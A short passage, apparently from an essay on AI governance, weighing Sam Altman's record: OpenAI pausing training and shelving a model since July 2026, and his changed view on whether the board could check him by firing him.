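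Altman's conduct since July 2026 gives some support to this argument, because OpenAI paused training and shelved a model, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. But he could also have decided otherwise. In 2023 he said publicly that people didn't have to rely on his judgment, because the board could fire him. He has since said that in practice this "didn't quite work", and the company's later rules have reportedly made firing him harder.
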